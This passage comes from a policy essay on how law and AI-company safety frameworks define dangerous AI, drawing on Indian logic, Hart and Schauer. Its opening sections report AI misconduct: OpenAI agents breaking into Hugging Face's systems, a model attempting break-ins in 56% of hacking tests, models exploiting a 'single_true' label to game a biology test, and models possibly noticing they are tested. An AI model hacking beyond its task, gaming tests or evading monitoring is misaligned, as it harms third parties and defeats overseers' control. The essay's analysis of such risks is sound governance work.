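The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model, not Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so the unreleased model was at most High, and the requirement for strict safeguards throughout development did not apply to it. For a High model, the framework required protection against the model's own misconduct before "large-scale internal deployment", and a test is arguably not a deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and did not cover every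 run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The AI Act's exception for models in development leaves a similar gap.

The thresholds also measure only what a model can do. How readily it ignores limits is a separate matter, and OpenAI's own results show how far the two can diverge. After the incident it set up tests in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. By the framework's definitions Astra is the more dangerous model, yet in this respect it behaved far better. (OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because models may realise that they are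 being tested.)

OpenAI's 2025 framework does consider conduct, listing "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards among its research topics, but it sets no threshold for it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory, but these also mainly describe abilities, such as evading a monitor. A reckless model could therefore be placed in a lower tier than a careful one if it is less skilled at hiding what it does.

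Anthropic reports on weapons, AI research and "alignment risk", the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. Its summaries for the autumn models mention no threshold for hacking, so a model could break into another company's computers without crossing any threshold they describe. Alignment risk does cover recklessness, and in August Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. But this is an overall estimate, with no criterion that a particular model could be shown to meet.

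OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. This adds a condition about how a model behaves, which the thresholds lack. OpenAI could have argued instead that its definitions were never meant to cover a break-in at one company, which does far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the behaviour behind the break-in could lead to worse harm. According to the framework, a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

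### Thresholds that companies can revise

Companies have a good reason to keep these definitions easy to change. Anthropic explains that it wrote its first policy in September 2023 for risks that did not exist yet, when language models were little more than chat interfaces. Models can now browse the web, run code and act for long periods without help.

The tests become outdated even faster than the wording. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for High hacking ability because models had nearly solved them. It dropped a biology test partly because some versions of a model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". Companies can replace such a test in weeks, but changing even one number in California's law would require the legislature to pass a bill.

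Companies also tend to revise their thresholds when a model is close to reaching them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 began to allow the release of "high" risk models with safeguards. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion, which it said did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion.

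Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month Opus 4.6 came close to the threshold for an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 described the AI research threshold in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress, which is much further away. After readers questioned that wording, Anthropic clarified it in April and said the substance had not changed significantly. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

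Revising a threshold when a model comes near it doesn't by itself show bad faith. People learn most about a threshold's flaws at that point, so an honest company and a self-serving one might both revise theirs then. One way to tell them apart would be for companies to publish whether each new model crosses the threshold under both the old wording and the new. OpenAI did something similar when it reported Astra's scores one last time on the biology tests it was retiring.

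Another objection is that companies apply the definitions they write. OpenAI and Microsoft at least planned an independent panel to confirm AGI, whereas a company's own executives decide whether a model is Critical, and a delay would hurt their business. Outsiders increasingly help gather the evidence. Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute all tested Astra, and Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. OpenAI still makes the decisions, but these assessors can show when one doesn't fit the evidence, which is harder to ignore than criticism from people who have seen only the published summary.

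California can partly enforce these policies, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. For OpenAI, however, that requirement applies to the Frontier Governance Framework. Its highest tier for hacking uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but its section on safeguards forbids only deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. The instruction to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so California probably could not enforce it.

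## Whether any definition can escape the three faults

Several philosophers and legal theorists have argued that a drafter cannot avoid every counterexample, however carefully they choose their words. The oldest of these arguments is a twelfth-century attack on the Nyāya school itself.

### Śrīharṣa's refutations

Śrīharṣa, a poet and philosopher from northern India, wrote *The Sweets of Refutation* to show that Nyāya philosophers could not define the things they claimed to know about. He held them to their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* explains that he required a definition to cover all the right cases and no others, avoid circularity, and name one property that all the cases share rather than list alternatives.

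Śrīharṣa first attacked a definition from Udayana, a tenth-century Nyāya philosopher, who called knowledge awareness of the truth that does not come from memory. Śrīharṣa replied with the example of a gambler who correctly guesses that a bookmaker's closed fist holds five shells. The gambler doesn't know how many shells there are, but the definition counts his guess as knowledge, so it is over-inclusive. A defender can add that the awareness must come from a method without defects, but then has to explain what a defect is. If a defect is whatever tends to produce false awareness, Śrīharṣa argued, the lucky guess still counts, because the exact causes behind it were enough to produce true awareness. If a defect is whatever tends to produce something other than knowledge, the definition is circular.

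According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the step about causes is poorly supported, but a more general worry remains. The worry is that whatever good features a method must have, someone can describe a method that has all of them and is right only by luck.

Dasgupta (1932), in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2*, traces most of Śrīharṣa's refutations to one circular set of definitions. A knower is someone who has knowledge, knowledge makes sense only by reference to a knower, and the thing known makes sense only by reference to both. Śrīharṣa concluded that the world of separate things is indefinable and that only pure consciousness is ultimately real.

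A long run of failed definitions doesn't prove that the next one will fail. The argument from circularity is more general, but it works best on very basic terms like "knower", which can't be defined in more familiar words. Legal terms are seldom that basic. California's definition of a frontier model relies on a count of arithmetic operations, which an engineer can make without knowing what a frontier model is. The definition is faulty because it leaves out models it should cover, and such counterexamples have to be found one at a time.

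Nyāya philosophers also had an answer to the demand for a single shared property. They gave definitions two purposes, distinguishing a thing from everything else and establishing how people use its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither purpose seems to need all of Śrīharṣa's requirements. A list of alternatives can distinguish a thing. A circular definition can't, but it may be the best available account of how people use a word. Gaṅgeśa, the fourteenth-century logician who answered Śrīharṣa, once defended a definition that he admitted distinguished its object from nothing, since it applied to everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020), he was satisfied that it explained how logicians used the term.

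That would be useless in a statute, which is meant to separate the systems it covers from the rest. But a list of alternatives is acceptable in a statute, and California uses one to set out the ways a catastrophe might come about.

### Gaṅgeśa and the monkey in the tree

Gaṅgeśa gave the most thorough demonstration of how to repair a definition. He wanted to define pervasion (*vyāpti*), the relation that makes an inference sound. Fire pervades smoke because there is fire wherever there is smoke, so anyone who sees smoke on a mountain can infer a fire. He rejected more than twenty definitions before accepting one. The first was roughly this:

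S pervades H if H never occurs in a place where S is absent.

The definition looks right when H is smoke and S is fire. The counterexample is a tree that always has monkeys in its branches. "This tree is in contact with a monkey, because it is this tree" is a good inference. But no monkey is touching the roots, so Nyāya logicians held that contact with a monkey is both present in the tree and absent from it, in different parts. The tree is then a place where H (being this tree) occurs and S (contact with a monkey) is absent, so the definition excludes a good inference and is under-inclusive.

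The repair is to ignore places where S is also present. Write S⁺x for "S is present in some part of x" and S⁻x for "S is absent from some part of x". The definition changes from

no x has Hx and S⁻x

to

no x has Hx and S⁻x without S⁺x.

The tree no longer counts against the inference, because it has a monkey somewhere. A law about AI that works "without human oversight" could have the same problem if a person checks half of what a system does.

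The next counterexample is "this is nameable, because it is knowable". Nyāya philosophers believed that everything can be named. The phrase "a place where nameability is absent" therefore refers to nothing, and they held that a statement containing such a phrase is neither true nor false. The repaired definition can't approve the inference, although they considered it sound. (A modern logician would approve it at once, because no counterexample exists.)

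Gaṅgeśa avoided the troublesome phrase by starting from properties that are absent somewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, one lists every property that is wholly absent from some place where H occurs. S pervades H if S is not on that list and H and S occur together at least once. Coldness is on the list for smoke because some smoky places are not cold, but fire is not on it. Nameability is never on a list, so the definition handles it without mentioning unnameable things.

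Later commentators kept testing even the rejected definitions. *Rucidatta Misra on the Vyaptipancaka Section of Gangesa's Tattvacintamani* (Wada 2015) translates a commentary from about 1505. In it, Rucidatta explains that one early definition failed even for smoke and fire, because it required that smoke never occur in anything different from a thing that has fire. A burning mountain has smoke, but it is different from a burning kitchen, which has fire. The next definition used the word "all", and it was unclear whether "all" makes sense when there is only one thing of the kind. Rucidatta proposed reading it as "without exception". Lawyers have similar arguments about plurals in statutes.

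Gaṅgeśa's repairs worked, though the result is much harder to read than the definition he started with. He could test each version on inferences that logicians of his school already agreed were good. A drafter of AI law has few agreed cases to test a definition on, and companies keep building new systems that it has to classify.

Gaṅgeśa accepted that nobody can rule out future counterexamples to a general rule, but he thought it reasonable to rely on the rule until one turns up. Diamonds, for example, which Nyāya philosophers classed as a kind of earth, had refuted the rule that iron can scratch anything made of earth. He pointed out that someone who claims to doubt that smoke comes from fire still lights a fire when they need smoke. This is a good answer for most purposes, but it is less reassuring for a definition of dangerous AI, because the first counterexample could be a dangerous system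 that nobody is regulating.

### Family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that there is always a shared property to find. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked readers to look at what people call games. Many have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither. Chess takes skill, while some card games are mostly luck. He saw only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. (Bernard Suits disputed even this example. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.)

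General intelligence may well be like this. Suppose one system reasons well and learns from experience, another learns from experience and works alone for weeks, and a third works alone for weeks and reasons well. No ability is common to all three, yet "at least two of these three abilities" covers them all, so a family of cases can still have a definition. Wittgenstein considered a similar proposal, that what the members share is the list of alternatives, and called it playing with words. That may be a fair objection to an account of what a word means, but a law only has to tell systems apart. A list can do that until someone builds a system that has only one of these abilities, together with a fourth that nobody listed.

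Wittgenstein also wrote that people can draw a boundary around such a concept for a special purpose, even though the concept was usable without one. Legislators do this. His argument is a reason to stop looking for a hidden feature that makes a system "really" AGI, but it doesn't rule out a legislature stipulating a good boundary.

### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Friedrich Waismann's essay *Verifiability* (1945) describes another difficulty. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nobody has a rule for whether to call it a cat. Waismann called this the "open texture" of concepts and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because borderline heaps are common, whereas "cat" has hardly any borderline cases now but could acquire some. More precise wording reduces vagueness, but no wording settles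 cases nobody has thought of.

A limit of 10²⁶ training operations is about as precise as legal language gets, but it works best if training ends. If a company released a model that kept learning from every conversation, its total might pass the limit in the third month of use, even though nobody had started a new training run. A court would then have to decide whether learning during use counts as training.

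The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law. His example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled cases from a "penumbra" of debatable ones, where the wording doesn't determine the answer and a judge has to choose.

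In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that the problem arises because lawmakers do not know future facts and so are uncertain about what they want. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park wanted peace and quiet there, but they had not considered whether this matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so their aim was unsettled too. The same may be true of a ban on superintelligence. If its sponsors have never considered a system that surpasses every medical researcher but can only answer questions, the target class T has no settled boundary at that point for any wording to match.

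Hart's argument doesn't cast doubt on the core cases. A car is still a vehicle, and a model that plans and carries out attacks on power stations is still dangerous AI. The penumbra causes more trouble when more cases fall into it. A rule about vehicles in a park has few such cases, but a definition of dangerous AI could have many, because each new model differs from the last.

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He took this to show that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without asking what it is for, but a truck is plainly a vehicle. The example shows instead that a rule can be clear and still cover something its purpose gives no reason to exclude.

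### Schauer on rules and their purposes

Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules on the mismatch between a rule's category and its purpose. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he imagined a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one of them annoys the customers. The purpose is to prevent annoyance, and "dog" is a generalisation about what causes it. The ban is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it admits a screaming child. Any rule that replaces its purpose with a more easily recognised category is open to both errors.

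The owner could let the staff admit any dog that seems unlikely to bother anyone, and remove any customer who does. They would then be applying the purpose directly, and the sign on the door would be only advice. If they have to follow the sign, their decisions will be wrong for every case in

(D ∖ T) ∪ (T ∖ D),

where D is the class the rule covers. A rule makes a difference to what conscientious people do only in these cases, because everywhere else the rule and its purpose recommend the same thing.

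Schauer's is the strongest of these arguments against expecting a definition to match its target class exactly, because it doesn't depend on vague words or strange inventions. Still, it shows only that a rule can go wrong, not that every rule has. For example, a tax collector who identified cows by their dewlaps might never make a mistake in a country without moose, which also have dewlaps.

Schauer did not conclude that rules are bad. People who apply a rule's purpose directly also make mistakes, and some of them have an interest in the result. A company that had to decide only whether its own model was "dangerous" would have a strong incentive to decide that it wasn't. A rule with known errors may be better than the judgement of the people who would decide without it.

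### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are better when the same kind of case comes up often.

Suppose a regulator must spend $5 million on research to find a good numerical threshold, or $1 million to draft a phrase such as "capable of large-scale harm". Applying the threshold to a model costs $20,000, and applying the phrase costs $220,000. The threshold costs $4 million more to write but saves $200,000 per model, so it recovers its extra cost after 20 models. If the threshold goes out of date after ten models, the phrase would have been cheaper.

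The case for standards is stronger for frontier models than in most areas of law, because the models are few, unlike one another and quickly superseded. A speed limit, by contrast, applies to millions of drivers for decades. But Kaplow also counted the cost to people who have to work out how the law applies to them. A vague standard could lead hundreds of small developers to hire lawyers over models that no regulator would ever examine. The EU tries to apply a rule to most developers and a standard to hard cases by combining a compute threshold with rebuttal and designation.

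### Choosing between errors

If some error is likely, a drafter must choose which kind to prefer. Suppose the drafter is comparing two proposed rules for 20 models, five of which are dangerous.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 12 | 4 |
| Dangerous models covered | 5 | 3 |
| Harmless models covered | 7 | 1 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 2 |

Rule B looks more accurate, with three mistakes to rule A's seven. But the mistakes differ in cost. Let m be the cost of missing a dangerous model and f the cost of covering a harmless one. Rule A costs 7f and rule B costs f + 2m, so rule A is better when

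7f < f + 2m, or m > 3f.

In words, rule A is better if a missed model costs more than three times as much as a wrongly covered one.

The value of f is low if developers only have to file a short report, and far higher if they face prison, as they would under the Sanders–Casar bill.

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which models are dangerous. If two of rule A's seven "harmless" models turn out to be dangerous, rule A's errors add up to 5f and rule B's to f + 4m, so rule A is better whenever m is greater than f.

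A reliable review can improve on both rules. Suppose evaluators examine all 12 models that rule A covers, at a cost of 0.2f each, and correctly release six of the seven harmless ones. The total cost is 12 × 0.2f + f = 3.4f, less than half of rule A's. If the evaluators also release one dangerous model by mistake, the cost rises to 3.4f + m, and rule A without review is better if m exceeds 3.6f. Drafters should therefore hesitate to rely on a review that sometimes misses dangerous models when the potential harm is most serious.

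### One definition for each purpose

How serious an error is depends on what the definition is for, so it seems natural to write different definitions for different purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes four: settling whether a particular system qualifies (adjudication), giving people a common vocabulary (coordination), supporting predictions (forecasting), and triggering protection early (risk-gating). A definition used for risk-gating can reasonably tolerate false alarms that one used for adjudication can't.

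The paper works out only the requirements for adjudication. It rates definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five questions: whether evaluators could agree on a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it takes a position on autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning is stable over time. The definition in OpenAI's Charter rates "partial" on all five. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery rates "high" on testing, breadth and comparison. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, and who may certify or revise it. A definition with a low rating is bad at settling disputes but might still be a good early warning.

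These ratings are tentative, as the paper acknowledges. One researcher chose the definitions, devised the questions and gave the ratings. Nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree, and no institution has used the method. The paper also gives no ratings for risk-gating, the purpose that matters most in regulating dangerous AI, so the case for separate definitions has been argued but not tested.

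The main objection is that people would use a verdict reached under one definition for purposes it wasn't meant to serve. If a regulator used a deliberately broad definition of AGI as an early warning, newspapers would report that AGI had arrived once a system met it, and a company could quote the regulator to its investors. Giving each definition its own name would mostly prevent this, but companies would still have the extra work of checking several boundaries instead of one.

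### Dropping the term "AGI"

"AGI" may have no use once each purpose has its own term. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, so a company's announcement that it has reached AGI would not help businesses or policymakers decide what to do. Sam Altman's complaints about the term also suggest that it may not be useful, and most of the laws on advanced AI already don't use it.

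*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that people who reject the term may be right about its defects, but they offer no threshold for deciding cases that already depend on it. A forecasting question about AGI, for example, still has to resolve. This is a reason to keep a definition for existing commitments, but not much of a reason to write new commitments that depend on one. OpenAI and Microsoft removed theirs by agreeing on dates.

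The more serious objection is that the replacement may be no better. "Agentic AI", a popular term for systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, is more specific than AGI. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared descriptions of such systems in eleven laws, guidelines and other frameworks with those of six developers. It concluded that the resulting rules are "simultaneously overbroad and underinclusive".

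The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several other agents, which leaves out a single agent with permission to change a company's database. The G7 countries' principles focus on "the most advanced" models. These include a leading model that only writes text, but not an older one that runs in a loop and takes actions. Osmond and Jego think the danger lies in the permissions and surrounding software that let a model act, which the definitions hardly mention.

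Part of this criticism is unfair. The AI Act and the American risk-management framework define AI systems in general, not agentic AI, and a definition of all AI isn't over-inclusive just because it covers AI that isn't agentic. The G7 may also have had other dangers of advanced models in mind.

Osmond and Jego offer their own definition, drawn from the developers' documents. It describes an agentic system as pursuing goals through several steps with little human intervention, while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this excludes any agent that ignores its guardrails. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would fall outside the definition because of the behaviour that made them dangerous. Deleting the phrase would fix this, but it shows that a new, narrower term can easily be under-inclusive too.

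### Regulating companies instead of models

Another proposal is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of classifying the models themselves. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and suggested identifying the companies by features such as how much they spend on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and auditors are used to checking it. The approach also covers models that a company never releases and models it has learned to train with less computing power. California already does some of this, but only for developers that train a model above the compute threshold.

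Suppose four large companies built 14 of the 20 models in the example, including four of the dangerous ones, and a start-up built the fifth dangerous model. A rule that covered the four companies would include ten harmless models and miss one dangerous one, so it looks worse than rule A on both counts. But each company could write a single safety plan for all its models, with little to add for the harmless ones, so the extra coverage might cost much less than ten separate assessments.

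The main objection to a spending threshold is that it can miss developers who spend little, such as start-ups. As training becomes more efficient, small companies will be able to build what only large ones can build now, and anyone can modify a powerful model that its developer has released for download. A lower threshold would catch more of these developers but would also cover many companies that build nothing dangerous.
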